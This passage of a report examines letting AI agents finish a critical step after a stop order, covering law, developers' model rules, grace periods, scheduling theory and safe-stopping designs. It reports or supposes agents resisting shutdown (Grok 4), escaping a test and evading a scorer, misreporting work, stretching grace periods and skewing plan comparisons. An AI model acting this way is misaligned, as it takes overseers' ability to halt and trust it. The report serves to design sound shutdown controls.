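None of these studies gave agents permission to finish a critical step and then measured how often they misused it. Munirathinam's study comes closest, since its standard includes such permission, but its task never required it.

The records case suggests a direct test, using agents that, as before, spend forty seconds moving each block and twenty checking it. Researchers could give half of the agents permission to finish a critical step before halting, send stop orders at random moments, and have a separate program record what each agent was actually doing.

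Two kinds of misuse would then show up. An agent that claimed to be moving a block during a check would be misreporting its work, by mistake or on purpose. An agent that overlapped its block moves would be harder to catch, but stop orders would reach it mid-move nearly every time instead of two times out of three. If only the agents with permission showed this pattern, the permission would have changed how they worked.

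The researchers would also need to count the agents that halted partway through a block despite having permission to finish it. An agent trained to stop at once might never use the exception, so it would never misuse it, but customers would still get the wrong bills because the agent stopped early.

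## What laws and AI developers' rules say about halting

Before a company lets its agents finish a critical step after a stop order, it has to check that the law allows this and that the model's developer hasn't trained the model to do something else. Very few laws or developers' rules forbid it, and almost none were written with it in mind.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act comes closest to a legal rule on how an AI system should halt. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

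The legal category "high-risk" covers AI for uses such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and some AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that moves customer records between databases would probably not be high-risk, but one that helps run a power grid could be.

The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build the stop procedure and explain it in the instructions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign people to oversee it. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions could still put people at risk. Perez points out that no public authority may press the stop button. Regulators can order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but they may give the company up to 15 working days to do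 so.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

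According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Regulators will presume that a provider who follows these standards complies with the Act. The standards could therefore define "safe state", a term the Act leaves undefined.

### What counts as a safe state?

Suppose the records agent did count as high-risk. On a narrow reading of the rule, it is in a safe state once its program is idle and can do nothing more, even if a block is half moved. On a broader reading, what it leaves behind must be safe too, so stopping immediately in the middle of a block would break the rule.

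The broader reading better fits Article 14's purpose, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under that reading, a provider could argue that finishing the block is part of the stop procedure. But the Act sets no time limit on that procedure. Nobody would accept an all-night migration as a way of stopping, though it is less clear whether a regulator would accept ten minutes. The Act's introductory notes call for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, which suggests that the agent should not decide how long the procedure lasts.

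Perez adds that there is no single place to stop an agent. The model usually runs on one company's servers, the agent's program runs on another's, and the program uses tools that belong to still others. If the developer switches off the model, the database may still carry out instructions the agent already sent. If the company cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power may destroy the logs needed to work out which records had moved. Whether the agent reaches a safe state depends on which of these stops people use and in what order, and no law in Perez's survey covers this.

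The Act can also give the duty to someone badly placed to carry it out. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, normally becomes the provider. The original developer may still be running the model, but it then owes the new provider only information, technical access and other help. That help is meant mainly for certifying the system rather than stopping it.

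### Older rules for machines and workplaces

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from January 2027, requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger protective movements, such as rollers reversing to free a trapped hand. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk.

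The AI Act specifies the state in which a system must end up but not how soon it must get there. It has no equivalent of the machinery rules' "as quickly as possible", so it leaves more room for an exception that lets a system finish a critical step before it halts.

For machines that drive themselves, the regulation limits a remote supervisor's controls to starting the machine, stopping it, or sending it to a safe position. The supervisor, not the machine, therefore chooses whether to halt it where it stands or let it move somewhere safer first.

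Under American workplace law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. The order can keep workers out of the dangerous area, but it can't exclude those needed to shut down operations "in a safe and orderly manner" or to keep a continuous process, such as a glass furnace, able to resume without a complete shutdown (29 U.S.C. 662).

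This completion exception is narrow. Under the statute, people may stay to make the plant safe or keep the furnace hot, but they have no right to stay to fill the day's orders. A judge also hears about the plant before issuing the order, whereas the manager who stops an agent may know nothing about the block it is moving.

Federal rules for chemical plants reduce that gap in knowledge by assigning emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California went further by allowing any refinery employee to recommend a shutdown. The state also gives the operator in charge of the unit, who knows what condition the process is in, the authority to order one.

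### Perez's survey of forty instruments

To see how common such rules are for AI, Perez surveyed forty laws, technical standards and company policies on governing AI, including national laws from the United States, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping:

- the EU's AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- two sets of Chinese measures, on generative AI and on humanlike chatbots
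- two South Korean framework acts
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and none of them requires a stop. Counting those thirteen as one would raise the proportion to seven out of 28. But some of the seven have little to do with halting a running system. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

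Only three of the seven are aimed at AI systems in operation: the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two South Korean acts. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require them to do so.

The South Korean act is the most relevant to critical steps. The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and whoever receives the request must comply unless they have "good cause" not to. A company whose agent was halfway through a dangerous step might argue that this was good cause for a short delay. But the provision doesn't define "good cause", and the exception applies to the company, not its agent. The company would also need a very strong reason if someone's life was at risk.

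Perez found that none of the forty gives a full account of how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve and when the system may restart. The Chinese measures on humanlike chatbots partly address what to preserve, since they require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to keep the relevant records. The records company would face all three gaps on the same evening. Someone would have to halt the agent and the billing software in the right order, keep the log that shows which records moved, and then decide when the bills are reliable enough to send.

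### Two American bills

No American law made specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly shut down a model, its training and every version of it under their control. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Perez calls SB 1047 the first proposal to recognise that stopping an AI system can itself do damage. The bill would have required developers to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to set out in advance when they would order one. But it left open whether a developer that found a high risk should delay the shutdown, arrange a backup first or go ahead anyway.

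In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It has not become law. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
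- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or kinds of use
- shut the system down

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what had happened. The company would have to save the model and its operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Asking for reconsideration would not delay the order, and disobeying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

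The bill gives less detail on how to stop safely. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving work that depends on it to a backup. A backup that could take over a half-moved block would help the records company, but the Secretary would only have to consider requiring one. The bill also has neither a safe-state rule nor a completion exception. This omission is odd because, in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu gives controlling transportation systems as an example of what AI now does, and such systems are poor candidates for an abrupt halt.

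The bill could also apply to an agent that finishes a step without permission. The incidents it covers include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, even if no one is hurt. An agent that carried on because it had decided by itself that the step was critical might count, and the developer would then have 15 days to report it. It would be much harder to call this interference if the overseer had agreed beforehand that the agent could finish the step. Companies that want to allow such exceptions would therefore have a good reason to put them in writing.

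A June 2026 case suggests how such an order might work. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do this. That is plenty of time to finish a forty-second block if someone warns the customer. Any agent still in a critical step when its model became unavailable would have had to leave the step unfinished.

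### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers' safety frameworks cover what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous. According to Perez, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one that is already running. Developers also have documents that describe how the model itself should behave, and these are more relevant to a half-finished step.

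Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should raise concerns before starting a task, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one that is finished or never started. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop halfway through.

That is almost the definition of a critical step, but the passage is about Claude's own doubts. When the person in charge has doubts and gives a genuine order to stop or pause, Anthropic asks Claude to comply, and to voice any disagreement without resisting. Anthropic's reasons are that halting is rarely harmful and that people need to be able to stop a model whose values may turn out to be flawed.

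So the constitution does not let Claude decide to finish a step after a stop order. In the records case, Claude should halt mid-block and tell the manager what state the records are in. If the manager ordered it to halt at the end of the block, Claude obeys by finishing the block. It is less clear what Claude should do if the company has a standing rule about finishing blocks and the manager types only "stop". The sensible reading is that "stop" means whatever the company has defined it to mean, but a cautious model might halt at once and would have good grounds in the constitution for doing so.

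OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out self-preservation and avoiding shutdown as goals for a model. For long tasks, it calls for an agreed scope of autonomy covering what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause and ask. The scope must also include a timer or something similar to keep the agent from running after its useful work is done.

This doesn't permit an agent to finish a step after a stop order either. However, the agreed scope is a natural place for a company to grant that permission, by listing "finish the current block, then halt" among the things the agent may do.

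The wording of such a rule matters under OpenAI's system for ranking instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from the developer who builds a product on the model and from the user, and that a "chain of command" determines which apply when they conflict. Developers outrank users, so if the company set up the agent as its developer and the manager is only a user, the company's rule about finishing blocks could take priority over the manager's "stop". The company wants that result if the rule covers one block. But if the rule refers vaguely to "critical work", the manager may have no way to halt the agent by talking to it.

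Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. In Palisade's maths quiz, Grok 4 usually carried on even when it was told to comply with the shutdown.

### Is halting rarely harmful?

Anthropic's premise is true of a chatbot, because a half-written answer does nothing and the user can ask again. It also holds for much of what agents do, such as reading files, searching the web and drafting reports. The agents in Munirathinam's server check could have stopped at any moment without causing harm.

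Halting immediately can be harmful for some agents with real tools. It usually is for the records agent, since two out of three stop orders would reach it mid-block. Nobody seems to have measured how many working agents are like this. Perez's incident data cover whether anyone stopped a system, but not how often stopping it did damage.

Even if halting a single agent rarely causes harm, a developer or a government can halt a great many at once. Suppose one agent in a thousand is partway through a critical step at any given moment. A manager who stops one agent will probably never notice the problem. But a developer who withdraws a model that runs a million agents will leave about a thousand critical steps half done at once, and the people who would normally repair them may have been relying on the same model. The Waymo cars in San Francisco caused trouble on a smaller scale for much the same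 reason.

Assuming that halting is safe still makes sense as a default for Anthropic, which can't know what tools its customers will connect to Claude. A model that treated halting as dangerous could justify continuing every job, including the great majority where stopping does no harm. The company running the agent, however, knows that its billing software can't handle a half-finished block. It has to work out for itself where the agent can safely stop, because neither the law nor the developer's rules will specify this.

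## How permission to finish can be limited

Once the company knows where its agent can safely stop, it can list the critical steps between those points and let the agent finish only those steps. It can also set a deadline for finishing, keep a way to cancel the permission, and check afterwards how the agent used it. Engineers have used versions of these limits on ordinary software for decades and have learned where each one is weak.

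### Listing critical steps before work starts

The list should state how long each critical step may take and the safe state in which the step ends. The records agent needs only one entry, for moving a block of a thousand records. This step may take up to 45 seconds and ends when the billing software is using all thousand new copies. Someone other than the agent approves the list before the migration starts. A separate supervising program then stores the list and, when a stop order arrives, checks whether a listed step is under way. The agent cannot add to the list, so it cannot gain time by calling something else critical.

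Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, tested an exception like this on a simulated robot car. They marked part of a junction as a zone where the car must not stop. If the car has to give way while inside the zone, it drives out before braking. Software checks before each move that the car could do this safely, so the car should not enter the zone unless it can get out. In the simulations, the car never stopped in the junction or hit anyone, though it took slightly longer to reach its goal.

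The check depends on other drivers braking when they have to, and Inala and colleagues had tuned it to simulated drivers. In related tests, where 18 people drove the other car from a keyboard, the robot car was not always safe.

A list doesn't work for an open-ended job such as negotiating with a supplier, because nobody can approve the steps in advance. The company could let the agent finish sending a message, but a much broader permission would again let the agent decide what to finish before halting.

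### Thirty seconds to finish

A grace period gives a program a fixed time to finish in an orderly way before a forced halt. On Linux, the SIGTERM signal asks a program to end, and the program can save its work first. The SIGKILL signal ends the program without giving it a chance to respond. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, sends SIGTERM, waits, and then sends SIGKILL to anything still running. The default wait is 30 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*.

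A thirty-second grace period is slightly too short for the records agent, which takes forty seconds to move a block. A stop order that arrived in the first ten seconds of a move would still force a halt mid-block. Since each block takes a minute including its check, this would happen to one stop order in six, compared with two in three without a grace period.

The company could raise the limit to 45 seconds. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* recommends a longer limit for any program that usually needs more than 30 seconds to shut down. This advice is sensible, but it bases the limit on how long the program takes to shut down, not on how long the halt can safely wait. If the agent became slower, the same reasoning would justify giving it more time.

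Kubernetes is stricter about clean-up work. Owners can supply a script to run before SIGTERM, but GoLinuxCloud's *Delete a Stuck or Terminating Kubernetes Pod* explains that the script and the program share the same 30 seconds. If the script is still running when that time is up, Kubernetes grants a single two-second extension. This is a good model because the extension is short and can't be repeated.

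According to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*, if the software managing the shutdown restarts during the wait, the full grace period begins again. This is probably harmless for ordinary programs, but an agent that could trigger those restarts could keep running indefinitely. The grace-period countdown should therefore run somewhere the agent cannot reach.

### A second order that ends the exception

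The manager may know that even forty seconds is too long, for example because the new database belongs to a thief. A second stop order should therefore cancel the permission and halt the agent at once. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* describes a similar option, in which operators can force a deletion with a grace period of zero.

A second order to stop is also better evidence than the first, because by then the supervising program may have told the manager that the block needs another 25 seconds. A manager who reads this and still orders a stop almost certainly has a reason to leave the block unfinished. In the model used earlier, this raises *q*, the chance that continuing is harmful, to nearly 1.

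People also repeat "stop" because nothing seems to be happening. If the company treats every repeat as a second order, the agent will sometimes halt mid-block for an impatient manager and cause about £100 in wrong bills, but if the company ignores repeats, the agent may one day finish a block that does £10,000 of damage. Given those figures, the agent should obey the repeat. A separate button that shows the time remaining would prevent some of the confusion.

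Katz's (2024) conference slides on shutting down Kubernetes programs list a fix for a bug in which the grace period had no effect the second time someone deleted a program. People seldom give a second order to stop, so a bug like this can go unnoticed for a long time. The company should test the second order as often as the first.

### A record the agent cannot change

The supervising program should record when each stop order arrived, which step was under way and how long the agent took to halt, so that someone can look for signs that the agent is stretching its permission. About two-thirds of stop orders should reach the records agent mid-move. Ten in a row would be suspicious, because that would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

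Ten stop orders might take months to accumulate, but the company does not have to wait for them if the program also records the nights when nobody stops the agent. If a block move is under way two-thirds of the time one week and nearly all the time the next, the agent has started to overlap its blocks.

A review comes too late to prevent the first misuse, and it is worthless if the agent can edit the record. Perez recounts that the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 also tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. He quotes investigators who thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

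### Why urgent work need wait for only one step

Limiting each step does not by itself limit the total delay, because several steps may occur between the order to halt and the halt itself. Computer scientists solved a version of this problem for real-time systems, in which jobs have strict deadlines.

In these systems, an urgent job can normally interrupt a less urgent one. But if the less urgent job holds a lock on data that the urgent job needs, the urgent job has to wait until the other has left the data in order. *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) shows how this wait can last indefinitely. Suppose a low-priority job holds the lock. A medium-priority job that does not use the data can interrupt it and run for any length of time, and the urgent job then has to wait for both.

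Part of the remedy is to lend the low-priority job the urgent job's priority until it releases the lock, so that the medium-priority job can't interrupt it. This still leaves a problem if the urgent job needs several pieces of data and a different job has locked each of them, because it may have to wait for all of those jobs in turn. Sha and colleagues prevent this with the priority ceiling protocol, which adds two rules:

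1. Each lock has a ceiling, equal to the priority of the most urgent job that may ever use it.
2. A job may take a new lock only if its own priority is higher than the ceiling of every lock that other jobs hold.

With these rules, less urgent jobs can make an urgent job wait for at most one protected section, which is the work a job does while holding a lock. Suppose two less urgent jobs, A and B, could both delay the urgent job, and A took its lock first. Because A can delay the urgent job, the ceiling of A's lock must be at least as high as the urgent job's priority. B could then take a lock only if its priority was higher than that ceiling, but B is less urgent than the urgent job, so this is impossible.

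Engineers can now calculate *R*, the longest time a job can take from its arrival to its completion:

*R* = *C* + *B* + Σⱼ ⌈*R* ÷ *T*ⱼ⌉ × *C*ⱼ

*C* is the job's own running time, and *B*, the blocking term, is the length of the longest protected section that can delay it. The rest is the time taken by more urgent jobs, each of which runs for *C*ⱼ once every *T*ⱼ. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. In one of Sha and colleagues' examples, a job needs 40 units of time, a less urgent job can block it for 30, and a more urgent job takes 40 out of every 100. The more urgent job runs twice before this one finishes, so *R* = 40 + 30 + (2 × 40) = 150, and the job just meets its deadline of 150.

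Nothing should be more urgent than the routine that halts an agent by saving its progress and cutting off its access. The last term therefore disappears, leaving *R* = *C* + *B*. Suppose the halt routine takes 2 seconds and each protected step takes 8.

- If only one step can delay the routine, the agent halts within 2 + 8 = 10 seconds.
- If five steps may run in a row, halting can take 2 + (5 × 8) = 42 seconds.

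The records agent could divide each block into five smaller ones of 200 records, each taking 8 seconds to move. This would cut the manager's longest wait from 42 seconds to 10, but only if the agent has to halt after the small block it is moving rather than finish all five. Small blocks also slow the work down. If the check takes 20 seconds whatever the size of the block, moving and checking 1,000 records takes 140 seconds instead of 60.

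The proof assumes that there is a single processor and that every job eventually releases its locks. Lecture notes from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, add that each protected section must have a known maximum length and that a job may use only locks from a set fixed in advance, much like the company's list of critical steps.

Ordinary programs can meet these conditions, but an agent may take two seconds or two minutes over the same step, or never finish it, so the grace period has to set the maximum time for the step. The halt routine must also run without pausing. If it pauses even once, for example to wait for a reply from the billing software, another step can run first, and the limit rises from 10 seconds to 18 seconds plus the length of the pause.

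### The Linux programs that nobody could kill

Linux has a completion exception with no time limit. When a program asks a disk for data, the disk often writes the data straight into the program's memory. If the program ended halfway through, the disk might write into memory that another program had started using. Linux can therefore put the program into uninterruptible sleep, in which it ignores every signal, including SIGKILL, until the disk has finished.

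This normally takes a fraction of a second, but if the disk never responds, the program waits forever. *TASK_KILLABLE* (2008), an article on the Linux news site LWN, explains that the only remedy was usually to restart the computer.

Programmers used uninterruptible sleep more than they had to, apparently to save work. If signals can wake a program, its programmer has to write code that notices the interruption and cleans up. Kumar (2008), in *TASK_KILLABLE*, an article for IBM, remarks that "a lazy programmer" might prefer uninterruptible sleep for this reason. In NetBSD, a similar operating system, uninterruptible waits were once mainly for fast operations, but Solfrank (1996), in *Re: Unkillable processes*, explains that a later design allowed them for other kinds of waiting too.

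Programmers also had a better reason to make file operations ignore signals, because many programs assume that reading or writing a file cannot stop halfway and go wrong if it does. Matthew Wilcox, a Linux developer, realised that this does not matter if the program is about to end, because it will never see the half-finished result. He therefore wrote a killable form of sleep, which ignores all signals except fatal ones. In *TASK_KILLABLE version 2* (2007), Wilcox estimated that one of the changes covered about 90 per cent of the occasions when he had tried to kill `cat`, a small program that displays files.

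Linux gained the killable sleep in 2008. According to LWN, developers used it in fewer than ten places at first. *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* (chrisdown.name, 2024) describes a search that found 539 matches for it in Linux's source code. Some waits still ignore SIGKILL. When a program survives SIGKILL, systemd, which starts and stops services on many Linux computers, marks the service as failed, keeps a record of what is holding it up and leaves the next decision to a person.

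The exception spread because it was convenient, not because any of these programs was trying to resist a halt, and Wilcox narrowed it by working out whom it protected. The company can narrow its agent's permission to finish in the same way. Finishing a block prevents wrong bills if the billing software will keep using both databases. But if the manager is about to abandon the new database and restore the old one from a backup, the half-moved block will disappear anyway, so the agent has no reason to finish it.

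### Robots that always have a way to stop

It would be better not to need an exception at all. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe a robot arm that can work close to people and stop safely at any moment. Many times a second, its software does the following:

1. It plans one small step of the task, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre.
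2. It calculates everywhere that the arm and any nearby person could be during that time.
3. If the whole sequence is safe, the arm takes the step. If not, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and every step it takes leaves it with a safe way to stop, so it stays safe for as long as it runs. Unlike an aircraft past V1, it never reaches a point where stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

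The definition of safety affects how much work the arm can do. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), an earlier version, required the arm to stop before anyone could touch it. The newer version allows contact if the arm is moving too slowly to injure anyone, so the arm can work faster. However, a halted arm may still be pinning someone against a table, and Thumm and colleagues leave that sustained pressure to a separate system.

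*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the same principle to driverless cars whose view is blocked. The car follows an optimistic plan only if it will still have a safe fallback at the next step, wherever other road users might go. In practice, the calculation assumes that they obey traffic rules, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light. The robot arm's guarantee is similarly limited because it depends on sensors measuring a person's position within a known error and delay.

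These calculations are much harder for most of what software agents do. For example, nobody can calculate every way a supplier might react to a half-finished negotiation. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on fallback plans for driverless cars. It finds that researchers typically handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on testing for situations that the system misinterprets or that differ from anything in its training.

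The principle still works for simpler jobs. Before the records agent starts a block, a program could check that the new database has enough space, that the connection works, and that there is a tested way to put a half-moved block back. If any check fails, the agent does not start the block.

### Plans that someone can call off

In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky imagines telling an AI to paint a car pink. The AI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves and do the painting. Switching off the AI does not stop the machines. In an abortable plan, the AI would design the machines from the start so that one instruction makes them all, including the copies, destroy themselves. The aim is for the half-finished plan and the abort together to affect the world as little as possible.

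This resembles the compensating steps in a saga, but it also affects which plan the AI chooses. The records agent, for example, could keep the old records until the whole migration is over instead of deleting them after each block. It could also give the supervising program a short script that points the billing software back at the old copies. Anyone could then halt the agent mid-block, and the script would restore that block within seconds. The script would also have to copy back any payments customers made in the meantime.

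An abort can itself fail. If some of the painting machines miss the instruction to abort, they will keep copying themselves, and the AI that built them may already be off. Yudkowsky also leaves open how to measure a plan's effect on the world, which is hard for anything less neatly structured than a database.

### The records case with 40 of 100 tables moved

Suppose the company keeps its customers in 100 tables, each with five blocks of a thousand records. Each block takes a minute to move, so the migration takes eight hours and twenty minutes, and an agent that starts at 6 p.m. will finish at 2:20 a.m. By 9:20 p.m. it has moved 40 tables. Seventy-five seconds later, when it is 15 seconds into the second block of the next table, the manager orders it to stop.

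Before the migration, the agent proposed listing a whole table as one critical step, because a half-moved table makes the company's reports awkward. The approver refused because every bill is correct at the end of each block. As a result, the agent can now continue for about 25 seconds instead of until 9:25.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:21:15 | The manager gives the order. The supervising program confirms that a block is under way, bars the agent from starting another and tells the manager how long is left. |
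| 9:21:40 | The agent finishes the block, and the program cuts off its access to both databases. |
| 9:22:00 | If the block is still unfinished, the 45-second grace period runs out. The program cuts off the agent's access anyway and runs the script that puts the block back. |

If all goes well, 202 blocks are in the new database and 298 in the old one, and every bill is correct. The last block still needs to be checked, but another program can do that later.

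Now suppose the manager has discovered that the new database belongs to a thief, and gives a second order at 9:21:20. The program halts the agent immediately and puts the half-moved block back. The thief already has copies of about 201,500 records, and finishing the block would have added 500. Because the steps are short, that would have been a small part of the damage, but the manager was still right to prevent it.

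Someone should read the record before restarting the agent. Perez describes how, after the government's order in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, then restored access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in stages. The company running the agent could similarly have it move one table and check the bills before leaving it to run overnight again.

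### When the forced halt does the damage

A forced halt can cause the harm that the exception was meant to prevent. Kubernetes' guidance on forced deletion warns of this in systems that allow only one copy of a program to run under a given name. Forcing a deletion frees the name immediately, whether or not the program has ended, so Kubernetes may start a replacement while the original is still working. An operator who forces a deletion is in effect promising that the original will never contact the rest of the system again.

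The company can keep that promise by revoking the agent's passwords before it starts a replacement. It can make half-moved blocks rare, though it can't rule them out. If each half-moved block costs £100 and two in three stop orders arrive mid-block, stopping immediately costs an average of about £67 per order. If the agent gets a grace period and one block in a hundred overruns it, the average falls to about 67p.

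A good average result is not enough when a single forced halt could kill someone. No hospital would force a surgeon to stop after 45 seconds while closing a patient's skull. For work like this, the job should pass to a person or a simpler program that can finish it safely when the grace period ends. If neither could take over, the company should not give the work to an agent.

### Plans with long critical steps

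An agent could respect all these limits and still prefer plans with long critical steps. In the blocking formula, *B* is the longest step that can delay the halt, so one ten-minute step on the list raises the longest possible delay to more than ten minutes, even if the agent rarely uses that step. The approver should therefore review the longest steps most carefully and ask for safe stopping points within them.

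Creating those stopping points can take a lot of work. One programmer, in LWN's *Comments on "TASK_KILLABLE"*, compared some operations to a highway with no exit before the destination, and said it took "some very hard work" to make it possible to leave in the middle. But an agent that writes code quickly has less reason to avoid this work than a programmer had in 2008. The company can ask it for a second plan with shorter steps and compare the two.

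The agent might make the second plan look worse than it is. The robot designs are less vulnerable to this, because their software rejects any step that lacks a verified way to stop, however the planner ranks it. But they also reject some steps that would have turned out fine.

### Approvers who approve everything

These limits also depend on an approver who is willing to refuse. The approver may be the manager who wants the migration finished by morning, or may not look closely. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, about half the ratings that a reviewer approved did not match the researchers' own. Perez also cites a 2022 article by Ben Green on the flaws of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms.

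Approving kinds of steps instead of individual steps keeps requests few enough for someone to think about them. The records company needs only one decision for all 500 blocks. The company could also include an occasional request that should be rejected, such as one that lists the entire migration as a critical step, to check whether the approver notices.

A test before approval can replace some of the judgement. Someone could halt the agent halfway through the step on a copy of the system and count the wrong bills. If there are none, the step probably isn't critical, even if the agent's description of it is persuasive. A negotiation with a real supplier can't be tested this way, so the approver should normally refuse entries for that kind of work.
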